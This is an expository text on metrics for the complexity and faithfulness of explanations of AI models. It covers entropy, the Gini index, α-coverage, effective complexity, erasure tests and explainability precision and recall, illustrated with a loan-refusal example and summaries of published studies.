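The maximum entropy for d features is log d, so explanations with more features can have higher entropy. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1, which is 1.875/2.32 = 0.81 for the loan refusal. Alternatively, raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of features. This number is 4 for an explanation with four equal shares and 2^1.875 ≈ 3.7 for the loan refusal, so the refusal's importance is about as spread out as if it had three or four equally important features.

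The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, is higher when the importance is more concentrated. To compute it for d features, one sorts the shares from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th share by 2i − d − 1, adds up the products and divides by d. With five features, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the refusal's index is 0.425. The index is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 − 1/d when a single feature has the whole score, which is 0.8 for five features.

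An even simpler measure is the threshold count, which is the number or fraction of features whose share exceeds a fixed value. The table compares these measures for the refusal and three invented explanations with five features.

| Shares | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Gini index | Shares above 0.1 | Shares above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 | 1.875 | 3.7 | 0.425 | 3 | 2 |
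| One main reason: 1/2, then four of 1/8 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| Four equal reasons: four of 1/4, one of 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Five equal reasons: five of 1/5 | 2.32 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Entropy can give the same score to an explanation with one main reason and four minor ones as to one with four equal reasons, although a reader would probably find it easier to say what the first is about. The Gini index rates the first as more concentrated. So does α-coverage, the fraction of features needed to reach a chosen share of the importance, when that share is half. The threshold count can favour either explanation, depending on the threshold. If five features have equal shares, none exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the most spread-out explanation gets the best possible count of zero. With thousands of pixels, even a very low threshold can have this effect.

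In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) computed all three kinds of measure for 13 explanation methods, using eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. The rank correlations between normalized entropy, the Gini index and the threshold count were only about 0.54 to 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also computed effective complexity, which removes features, starting with the least important, until the model's output changes by more than a set amount, then counts those left. It correlated very weakly with entropy and the Gini index and not at all with the threshold count. One likely reason is that effective complexity depends on how the model responds, whereas the other three use only the explanation's scores.

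### Trading entropy against unfaithfulness

Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, use entropy both to choose an explanation and to grade it. They object to measuring complexity by counting coefficients, and give the example of two equally accurate linear models with six coefficients each. Two coefficients stand out in the first model, while none do in the second. They consider the first much easier to interpret, though both have the same number of coefficients.

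Their method, TERP, explains a single prediction by approximating the model with a linear one near the input. It randomly alters the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits linear models to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. It begins with the single feature that works best, then adds the feature that improves the fit most, and continues until it has an explanation of every length. It computes two quantities for each:

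- Unfaithfulness, U, is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the linear model's outputs and those of the original model.
- Interpretation entropy, S, is the entropy of the coefficients' shares, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

TERP then looks for the explanation with the smallest value of

ζ = U + θS.

A higher θ puts more weight on simplicity. The formula is modeled on the free energy of a physical system, in which temperature sets the balance between energy and entropy.

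Mehdi and Tiwary state two theorems for independent features: interpretation entropy increases with the number of features, and it increases as unfaithfulness decreases. A short argument makes the first plausible. Adding an independent feature leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so if the new feature's share is q, the entropy before normalization goes from H to (1 − q)H + h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If features are added in decreasing order of importance, the (k + 1)-th has a share of at most 1/(k + 1). For shares that small, h(q) is greater than qH, so the entropy rises. In a different order it can fall, for example when a dominant feature is added to several weak ones.

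The loan model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the random alterations change the five features independently, and typical changes are worth 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points.

| Features in the explanation | Unfaithfulness | Entropy divided by log 5 | Entropy divided by log of the number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.137 | 0 | undefined |
| Income, debt | 0.036 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Income, debt, years in job | 0.012 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
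| All except savings | 0.006 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| All five | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that the choice of divisor matters. Dividing every entropy by the logarithm of five gives values that increase with length, as the theorem requires. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for its own length makes the longest explanation appear simpler than the one with two features.

With the fixed divisor, the best explanation is income alone if θ is above 0.26, income and debt if θ is between 0.12 and 0.26, three features if θ is between about 0.05 and 0.12, and all five features if θ is lower. TERP chooses the explanation that remains best over the widest range of θ, here income and debt, so the user does not have to set θ by hand. However, the rule only considers ranges between two calculated values of θ, so it can never choose a single feature or the full list. It also does not use information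 about what readers need.

Mehdi and Tiwary applied TERP to a neural network that sorts the shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, into three states, using eight inputs that describe four angles in the molecule. They explained the network's predictions for 713 shapes, using 5,000 altered versions of each. For the transition between two of the states, TERP identified an angle that earlier research had also found to be relevant. This supports the faithfulness of the explanations, but it doesn't test whether low entropy makes them easier to understand.

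### Changes in the score that have nothing to do with the reader

Suppose the lender's form asks for both annual and monthly income, and the model takes half of the income points from each. Its decisions stay the same, but the largest share, 1/2, becomes two shares of 1/4, and the entropy rises by 0.5 bits to 2.375. The effective number of features rises from 3.7 to 5.2, and the Gini index falls from 0.425 to 0.27. In general, splitting a feature with share p into k equal copies adds p log₂ k bits. Exact copies are rare, but real data often contains several features that carry nearly the same information, and some explanation methods divide the credit between them. Mehdi and Tiwary's theorems don't cover this case because they assume independent features.

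Now suppose instead that the form has five more questions, which the model ignores, so their scores are zero. The applicant still has the same five reasons to read, and the entropy stays at 1.875 bits. But the normalized entropy drops from 0.81 to 0.56, because the maximum is now log₂ 10, and the Gini index rises from 0.425 to 0.71. Normalization therefore doesn't make it safe to compare explanations from a dataset with ten features to those from a dataset with a thousand, especially if most of the thousand are irrelevant.

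An explanation can also get a perfect result on these measures by chance. If a computer picks one of the five features at random and gives it the whole score, the entropy is 0, the effective number is 1 and the Gini index is at its maximum. This deliberately uninformative control shows that a good result is no evidence that the explanation describes the model. Entropy is calculated from the scores alone, so swapping the scores of income and savings leaves it at 1.875 bits, even though the explanation becomes badly wrong.

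Averaging explanations can reduce noise, but the average can have higher entropy than any of the original explanations. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two features, where one explanation method assigns the scores [−1, 0] and another assigns [0, 1]. Both explanations have zero entropy, the minimum, but their average, [−0.5, 0.5], has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two features.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed two procedures that search for a combination with lower entropy. One of them looks for the mixture of two explanations that has the lowest entropy. On an image of a handwritten digit, it reduced the complexity to 3.208, from 3.688 for the best single method. For [−1, 0] and [0, 1], the mixture it looks for would be one of the two originals, so the other would have no influence on the result. Both originals have the same entropy, so choosing between them requires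 a test of faithfulness.

The entropy also depends on how scores are turned into shares. Machine-learning software often uses the softmax function, which replaces each score a with e^(a/τ), where τ is called the temperature, and then divides by the total. For the absolute scores 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, softmax gives an entropy of 0.17 bits at a temperature of 1 and 2.23 bits at a temperature of 8, while ordinary shares give 1.875 bits. Choosing the temperature can therefore produce almost any answer. Softmax also makes the entropy depend on the unit of the scores, which ordinary shares do not. If the lender counts in tenths of a point instead of points, every score is multiplied by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Softmax also gives a positive share to features with a score of zero.

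Sometimes the settings of the explanation method almost completely determine the score. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds groups of pixels that jointly affect an image classifier, and uses the Gini index to assess how comprehensible the heatmaps are. The user sets the number of groups, normally five, and the maximum number of values in each group.

If m out of N values have equal scores and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − m/N. A typical input for such classifiers has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Five full groups would then give the following results, which nearly match those reported for one of the networks:

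| Maximum values per group | Gini index from 1 − m/N | Gini index reported |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The index in this experiment therefore adds little information beyond the size limit. The faithfulness score measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls when estimates replace the most important pixels. It varied only between 0.37 and 0.42 and showed no steady trend beyond a slight advantage for the smallest groups.

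Mehrotra and colleagues normally use a segmentation program, which divides the image into regions, to keep each group within one region. When they left it out on bird photographs, the Gini index rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for all four networks, but faithfulness fell for three of them, in one case from 0.65 to 0.56. Someone choosing between the two versions by Gini index alone would have picked the less faithful one for those three networks.

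### Where the pixels lie

The measures so far also fail to capture how pixels are arranged in an image. If a heatmap gives equal scores to four pixels and zero to all the others, its entropy is 2 bits whether the four form a small square or lie in the four corners of the image. Shuffling all the pixels of a detailed heatmap until it looks like static changes neither the entropy nor the Gini index.

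*Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness to close this gap. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If the four pixels form a square, three links of length 1 connect them. If they are the corners of a ten-by-ten grid, the three links have a total length of 27. The measure combines the spread and cohesion of the important points into one score. Heatmaps score better when their important points cover a small area and form a few tight clusters. Mesgari and colleagues report that the score reliably distinguishes explanation methods and reveals structural differences between models.

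However, compactness is not always desirable. If a classifier recognizes a football match from the ball and two distant goalposts, a faithful heatmap has to highlight places that are far apart. The measure also requires a meaningful distance between features, which exists for pixels but not for features such as income and debt.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared six explanation methods on six networks, using ImageNet photographs. Their results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Most of the methods are variants of integrated gradients, which changes a blank image into the actual one in small steps and adds up each pixel's influence on the output along the way. Their own variant, ERIG, uses a softmax at each step to divide the change in output among the pixels.

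Their measures of concentration included normalized entropy, the Gini index, histogram entropy (how evenly the heatmap's pixels are spread over 256 grey levels), and the heatmap's size after JPEG compression as a fraction of its original size. They also introduced two measures of noise, one of which applies a filter that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. The filter gives zero where the scores are constant or change at a steady rate, and large values where they change abruptly. The noise score is −log₁₀ of the estimated variance, so higher values mean less noise. The table shows the results for ResNet101.

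| Method | Normalized entropy | Histogram entropy (bits) | JPEG size | Gini index | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 5.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 6.6 |
| IDGI | 0.891 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 9.4 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.998 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 6.6 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.998 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.997 | 6.7 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 10.1 |
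| ERIG | 0.875 | 4.2 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 16.8 |

ERIG produces the most concentrated heatmaps by entropy and compressibility, but it comes third by the Gini index, behind IDGI and guided integrated gradients. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI gives a few isolated pixels extremely high scores, which raises the Gini index, while the rest of the heatmap still flickers. SmoothGrad is last on three of the concentration measures but second on noise. The rank correlation between the noise scores and any concentration measure was at most 0.66 across all networks and methods, and at most 0.43 without ERIG. The noise scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.91 to 0.93, with two measures of how far a heatmap shifts when the input changes slightly.

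Myana and colleagues calculated the normalized entropies in the table from the grey levels of the heatmap image, so they differ somewhat from the complexity that Bhatt and colleagues defined, which uses the absolute scores. If a score of zero appears as medium grey, as is common for heatmaps with positive and negative scores, every irrelevant pixel receives a substantial share of the total. This may be why four of the six methods have almost the maximum entropy on every network.

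The noise score has weaknesses too. A completely flat heatmap has no noise, so it would get a perfect score without revealing anything about the model. The score also depends on scale, so multiplying all the attributions by ten lowers it by 2 even though every share stays the same. ERIG's largest lead is on a measure that its developers introduced with the method. They acknowledge that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness and recommend using the score alongside other tests.

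Myana and colleagues also checked how well the heatmaps matched the outlines of objects. IDGI had the lowest overlap on every network, although it had the highest Gini index on five of the six. On ResNet101, its overlap was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for ERIG. Its heatmaps were concentrated, but mostly outside the object. This is a flaw only if the network relied on the object. If the network recognized a boat by the water, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water.

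### Making explanations of different kinds comparable

An explanation's entropy depends on what the method assigns scores to, which varies between methods. Some methods score every pixel, or every number in the model's representation of a word. Others change whole words or image patches and give each one a single score. Saifullah and colleagues point out that the coarser explanations tend to get lower complexity scores for this reason alone.

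They therefore convert every explanation to the same units before computing the measures. Each group is a word for text and its position on the page, and a patch for the image. They add up the scores within each group and scale down the totals for larger groups, so that a word doesn't appear more important just because the model splits it into several pieces. They then normalize the entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups, which varies from document to document.

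Grouping also solves the problem of duplicate features. If annual and monthly income form one group, the entropy of the refusal falls back from 2.375 to 1.875 bits. But the choice of groups can change the result considerably. If the lender puts income, debt and savings into a group called "money" and the other two features into one called "record", the shares are 13/16 and 3/16, and the entropy is only 0.70 bits. The applicant can no longer tell whether income or debt was the main problem. Adding up the scores within a group can also hide conflicting effects, because +3 and −3 cancel out. Saifullah and colleagues found words whose large positive and negative scores almost cancelled out in their combined view of text and layout.

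Explanations of text can also differ in the number of items they contain. A fact-checking model, for instance, compares a claim with a piece of evidence. If the claim has 10 words and the evidence has 20, a method that scores single words produces 30 scores, with a maximum entropy of 4.9 bits. A method that scores pairs, with one word from each text, produces 200 scores, with a maximum of 7.6 bits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore shortens all the explanations of an input to the same number of items before calculating the entropy. That number is how many phrase pairs a third type of explanation finds in the input.

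Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) introduced a comparison of the entropies of explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. In tests with two language models and two datasets, single words and pairs of phrases had similar entropies, while pairs of words had higher entropies and often did worse than a random baseline. The researchers conclude that single words and pairs of phrases may be easier to understand. But the calculation counts "the most populous county in the USA" paired with "Los Angeles County" as one item, the same as a single word. They acknowledge that their framework adjusts only for the number of words or word pieces, and they suggest involving people to find out what other effects the pairing has.

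Shortening a list of scores before computing the entropy also hides how much of the total the removed scores made up. Keeping only the refusal's two highest scores, 8 and 4, gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. An explanation with scores of 8 and 4 followed by a hundred scores of 1 would have the same entropy if shortened the same way, although its top two features account for only about a tenth of the total.

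Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also use a list of fixed length, but they combine it with other tests. They look for internal features, which are patterns inside a language model, that promote a recognizable group of words. For each internal feature, they calculate the entropy over the 100 words or word pieces it promotes most. Low entropy means that the effect is concentrated on a few of them, but those few could still be unrelated. Liu and Deng therefore also require the top ten to be similar in spelling and to have similar representations in the model. Dropping any one of the three requirements let more internal features pass.

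## How much the top-ranked features cover

A refusal letter usually has room for only a few reasons, so it matters how much of the model's decision they account for. α-coverage is the smallest fraction of features whose attribution shares add up to at least α. Computing it means sorting the shares from largest to smallest, adding them until the total reaches α, and dividing the number of features added by the total number of features. In the lender's refusal, income and debt together account for 75% of the importance, and years in the job raise the total to 87.5%. Reaching 80% takes three of the five features, so the α-coverage is 0.6. Lower values mean that fewer features account for most of the importance.

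Adding irrelevant features improves the result, as it does with normalized entropy. Five more questions that the model ignores would lower the α-coverage to 0.3. Reporting the count too, as "three of five" or "three of ten", is safer.

### Comparing whole models

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues proposed this measure under the name α-feature importance in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). They use it to compare models rather than single explanations. They measure a feature's importance to the whole model by shuffling its values among the cases and checking how much worse the model predicts.

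Munoz and colleagues also measure how far the shares are from being equal, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One way to calculate it is to average the actual shares with equal shares, take the entropy of the result, and subtract the mean of the two original entropies. For the refusal, this gives 2.21 − (1.875 + 2.32)/2 ≈ 0.11 bits. They treat 1 as the ideal value, but no explanation can reach it. Even when one feature has the whole score, the divergence is 0.61 with five features and 0.96 with 101, so values from datasets with different numbers of features aren't comparable.

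A third measure, the fluctuation ratio, uses the curve of the model's average prediction as one feature changes. It is the fraction of steps at which the curve switches between rising and falling. The table shows results for the Adult dataset of census records and a dataset of US crime rates.

| Model | Adult: 80% coverage | Adult: divergence | Adult: fluctuation | Crime: 80% coverage | Crime: divergence | Crime: fluctuation |
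|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.125 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.089 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees | 0.083 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.129 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Linear model | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.208 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.485 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The crime figures are consistent with a total of 101 features, of which the random forest needs 9 and the neural network 49. On both datasets, the model that needs the fewest features also has the most erratic curves, so a reader would have fewer features to consider but would find it harder to say what each one does. The neural network had the largest prediction error on the crime data, so a poor fit may partly explain why its importance is spread over so many features.

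Other measures describe how much the important features vary. Rank alignment compares the top features overall with those in subgroups, such as cases with low and high predictions. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. On the crime data, it was 0.71 for the linear model and 0.20 for the random forest, so the forest's overall top features are a poor guide to particular subgroups. Two further measures describe how a feature's rank and share vary from case to case. Their formulas give 1 for complete stability, but the published tables list 0 as the ideal, so anyone who reuses the numbers should check whether higher values mean more or less stability.

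Munoz, da Costa and a third team member work for Holistic AI, a London company that supplies tools for assessing AI systems and benefits if such metrics become standard. The team added the metrics to a public Python package. The experiments show that the metrics distinguish between models, but they had no human participants, so they don't show that people understand models with lower α-coverage better.

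### The choice of α

Suppose explanation P has one share of 0.80 and five of 0.04, while explanation Q has shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and three of zero. The top-ranked features then hold the following percentages of the importance:

| Features kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 84% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Q | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P needs fewer features than Q at α = 80% (one versus two) but more at 95% (five versus three). Both rankings are correct, because P has one dominant feature and a long tail of small ones, while Q has only three features. Somebody who picks α after seeing the results can therefore choose which explanation ranks as simpler. Small errors can also change the count. If Q's two largest shares were each 0.399 instead of 0.40, Q would need three features to reach 80%.

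The best solution is to publish the whole curve, which takes up little more space than a single number. Dembinsky and colleagues also list a measure of size that combines many thresholds into one curve. Averaging the α-coverage curve would lose the advantage of publishing it, because the average is another form of the Gini index. For d features, the Gini index equals twice the average height of the curve minus (d + 1)/d. P's average is 90% and Q's is 87%, which makes P look slightly more concentrated and hides the crossing of the two curves.

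### Keeping the prediction instead of the scores

Eighty percent of the importance scores is not the same as eighty percent of the prediction. The model's decision may depend on fewer features than the scores suggest, or on more. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, introduced effective complexity, which tests this on the model itself:

1. Rank the features by the absolute values of their scores.
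2. Keep the top k features at their actual values.
3. Vary all the other features over the values they could take, and calculate the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions move from the original one.
4. Find the smallest k for which the average loss stays below a chosen tolerance.

In the loan example, suppose that each feature outside the top k takes either the applicant's value or the reference value, with equal probability, and that the loss is the fraction of decisions that change. If only income stays fixed, 31% of decisions change. If income and debt stay fixed, the total is never above −12, so the lender always refuses and no decisions change. With a tolerance of 10%, the effective complexity is therefore 2, one less than the number of features needed for 80% of the scores. If the loss is instead the average change in points, it is 2 points with income and debt fixed and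 1 point with three features fixed, so a tolerance of 1.5 points gives an effective complexity of 3. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss, the tolerance and how the other features vary.

Unlike α-coverage, effective complexity can reveal a wrong explanation. If somebody swaps the scores of income and savings, α-coverage is still 0.6. But effective complexity, with a tolerance of 10% of decisions, rises from 2 to at least 4, because income now ranks near the bottom and keeps varying.

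Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found the same effect with a formula of six variables, two of which don't affect the output. Random scores had an effective complexity of 6, compared with 3 or 4 for three real explanation methods. One of the four active variables, x₂, hardly matters at the input they chose. Moving it anywhere between 0 and 1 changes the output by at most 0.17, while moving x₀ over the same range changes it by almost 1.9. Two of the methods ranked x₂ low enough to leave it out. The third, integrated gradients, ranked x₀ below x₂ and needed all four active variables.

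On a news excerpt about men accused of plotting a coup, integrated gradients did best, with an effective complexity of 6 words against 13 and 17 for the other two methods. When the researchers kept only each method's top words and replaced the rest with random ones, the classifier still predicted the original topic 76% of the time with the 6 words, compared with 75% and 77% for the 13 and 17 words. This is a single excerpt, and the predicted topic changed in about a quarter of the trials even with the supposedly important words in place. Integrated gradients also ranked individual words poorly, so a method can find the right group of words without ordering them correctly.

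### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two erasure tests fix the set of features in advance. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them for language models, where an explanation may consist of a few highlighted words. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

sufficiency = s(full input) − s(only the highlighted features),

comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(everything except the highlighted features).

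The highlighted features should have a low sufficiency value, which means they almost reproduce the answer by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means the model depends on them.

If a model just adds up points, and s is the number of points lost, the two tests always agree. Income and debt account for 12 of the 16 lost points, whether one keeps only these two or removes them. With interactions, however, the tests can disagree. Suppose another lender's model gives these probabilities of refusal, depending on what it knows about the applicant:

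| Known facts | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 0.1 |
| Income and debt | 0.5 |
| Income and missed payments | 0.5 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.9 |

Income alone has a better sufficiency score than debt alone (0.4 compared with 0.6, where lower is better), but debt has the better comprehensiveness score (0.4 compared with 0.1, where higher is better). Income's comprehensiveness is low because debt and missed payments together are enough to make refusal likely without it.

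Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also contradict a third common test. They argue that the term "faithfulness" does not specify what an explanation is meant to convey about the model, so the choice of test must be justified by the setting. Their example is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. For an applicant who wants to know which single problem to fix, comprehensiveness seems more relevant, because the probability of refusal falls to 0.5 without the debt but is still 0.8 without the low income.

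Sufficiency also depends on features outside the explanation. It can be negative if the rest of the input is evidence against the model's answer, because removing it then makes the model more confident. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compares sufficiency with other ways of using the words that people highlight as reasons. It concludes that sufficiency captures how the surrounding text interferes with those words, and that highly informative highlights are unlikely to help a model classify the text correctly.

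Both tests still require someone to choose α, which sets how many features to highlight. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) runs them repeatedly, adding another 5% of the words each time. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) also uses soft versions, which alter each word according to its score instead of keeping or removing it. For images, researchers often plot the output as they delete pixels in order of importance, or insert them into an empty image, and measure the area under the curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the ranking of features directly for these areas, so a good result on the same curves is not independent evidence for the ranking.

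### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models can't accept an input with a missing value, so a test has to replace it with something, such as zero, an average, random noise or a blurred patch. The choice can determine which explanation scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Replacing x₁ with zero changes the output by 3 and replacing x₂ changes it by 5, so x₂ is more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for x₁, which makes x₁ more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the best explanation methods for linear models depend on the replacement in this way. The best methods include integrated gradients, which accounts for the feature's value, when the test uses zeros, and saliency, which uses only the slope, when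 it adds noise.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier, and the ranking by deletion changed greatly with the replacement. The ranking by insertion was more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, unlike the network's training images, and it favours methods that quickly make the image less unusual. About 80% of the insertion score came from these unusual images. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image realistic. The researchers generate a replacement for each network by searching for an image that produces almost no activity in one of its last layers, which improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

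Saifullah and colleagues choose feature replacements for document models by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random with each candidate and selecting the one that harms the model's performance least. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any additional harm probably comes from unrealistic inputs. But Picard and colleagues found that the more realistic replacements for images also removed less information, so the least harmful candidate may leave more of the original evidence in place.

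Another option is to retrain the model without the features in question, so that their absence is no longer unusual. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that this tests a different model. If the retrained model does just as well, it may have learned to use a correlated feature that the original model ignored.

### Coverage across a dataset

In a third sense, coverage describes a set of explanations. Suppose a lender's model uses five features and refuses five applicants, each because of a different feature. Each explanation needs only one of the five features, so its α-coverage is 0.2. If we average the importance shares across the explanations, each feature has 0.2 of the total, and reaching 80% takes four of the five features. So a model whose individual decisions are simple to explain can still be complicated to explain as a whole, for example to a regulator.

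Dembinsky and colleagues measure coverage by counting explained inputs or outputs instead of features. Which inputs count as explained depends on the method. For instance, a set of typical examples covers every case close enough to one of them. A list of rules that can only lead to "refuse" covers one of the two possible outputs. The reviewers rejected a related measure, the fraction of features that change in at least one of a dataset's counterfactuals, because it is unclear whether a high or a low value is better. For example, if the lender decides by income alone, counterfactuals that change only income are right.

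Systems that write recommendations also use feature coverage, but there a feature is usually a property of the product, such as a hotel's location. *FIRE* (2025) lists two common measures. The feature coverage ratio is normally the number of distinct features mentioned across all the generated texts, divided by the number of features in the dataset. If 1,000 texts mention 30 of 200 features, the ratio is 0.15. The feature matching ratio is the fraction of texts that mention the feature they are supposed to mention. If a control system inserted one random feature into each of the 1,000 texts, its expected coverage ratio would be about 0.99, but only about one text in 200 would mention the right feature. The coverage ratio therefore measures variety and should be reported with the matching ratio. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) points out that customer reviews often contain passages that explain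 nothing, so even a match is weak evidence if the intended feature comes from a review.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) computes the fraction of relevant features that a text mentions, separately for features that support the model's answer and those that contradict it. The result depends on how a program detects mentions. An exact search for "debt" misses "debts". A search that reduces words to their basic form finds "debts" but still does not match "you earn too little" to income.

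The features that keep recurring can be more informative than a ratio. Saifullah and colleagues identified the words that most often ranked in the top 1% across a dataset. In a collection of documents from the tobacco industry, "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" ranked highly for several types of document. Neither word helps tell a letter from a budget, so the model may have learned a peculiarity of the collection.

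### Correlated features and interactions

When two features carry nearly the same information, the division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied this in *The Attribution Impossibility* using SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by averaging each one's contribution over many combinations of the others. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, and retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two ranks first. Over 20 retrainings, each can rank first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining and put all features in order.

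α-coverage can conceal this instability, because it stays the same when income and the debt ratio swap shares, although the applicant then receives a different main reason.

How much the top features cover also depends on the type of model. In the analysis by Caraker and colleagues, when two features have a correlation of ρ, boosted trees give one of them 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other. Lasso, a linear model that can set weights to zero, gives all of the importance to one feature, while large random forests split it about equally. If two features with a correlation of 0.8 together hold 60% of the total importance, their shares would be about 0.44 and 0.16 for boosted trees, 0.60 and 0 for Lasso, and 0.30 each for a random forest. Covering half of the total then takes one feature with Lasso and two with the others. Lasso looks simplest because it ignores one of two equally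 informative features. In practice, boosted trees show a smaller imbalance than the formula predicts.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that correlated features can also receive scores with opposite signs. If one gets +5 and the other −4, their net effect is 1 point, but they add 9 points to the total of absolute values, which lowers every other feature's share.

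Tests that change the input can either preserve correlations between features or break them. If a form asks for both annual and monthly income, varying them independently creates applicants who earn £30,000 a year and £10,000 a month. If the two have to match, monthly income can't vary once annual income is fixed, so effective complexity may count one feature instead of two. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes the same dilemma for importance measured by shuffling, the method Munoz and colleagues use. Shuffling freely tests the model on unrealistic cases, while shuffling only among similar cases underestimates the importance of correlated features. Comprehensiveness has a similar weakness, because removing one of two duplicate features may not change the model's output.

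Grouping duplicate features helps here, as it does with entropy. In an experiment in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), SHAP and another method both ranked blocks of correlated features correctly once the researchers averaged the scores within each block.

Grouping doesn't solve the problem of interactions. In the table of refusal probabilities, one could score each fact by how much it raises the probability on its own. Income then gets 0.4, debt 0.2 and missed payments 0, so income and debt cover 100% of the importance. But together they raise the probability of refusal only from 0.1 to 0.5, which is half the increase that all three facts produce (from 0.1 to 0.9). If one instead scores each fact by how much the probability falls without it, debt and missed payments get 0.4 each and income gets 0.1. At α = 80%, the α-coverage is two out of three with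 either method, but the top two facts are income and debt with the first method and debt and missed payments with the second.

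## Precision and recall of explanations

Precision and recall come from the evaluation of search engines. If a search returns 10 documents, 6 of them relevant, and the collection contains 30 relevant documents, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/30. *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* (Abdollahi and Nasraoui, 2016) applies both measures to recommender systems, replacing "relevant" with "explainable".

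### When a recommendation counts as explainable

Abdollahi and Nasraoui worked with matrix factorization, which gives every user and every film a short list of learned numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. These numbers mean nothing to a user, so an explanation has to draw on something else, such as people with similar taste: "Seven of the ten users most like you have rated this film."

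To check whether such an explanation is available, they find the k users whose ratings are most similar to the user's and calculate the fraction of these neighbours who have rated the film. The film is explainable for this user if that fraction exceeds a threshold θ. With ten neighbours and θ = 0.2, at least three must have rated it. With θ = 0, one is enough, even if that neighbour hated the film, because the number of stars doesn't matter.

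For each user,

explainability precision = explainable items recommended / items recommended,

explainability recall = explainable items recommended / explainable items.

Averaging over all users gives Mean Explainability Precision (MEP) and Mean Explainability Recall (MER).

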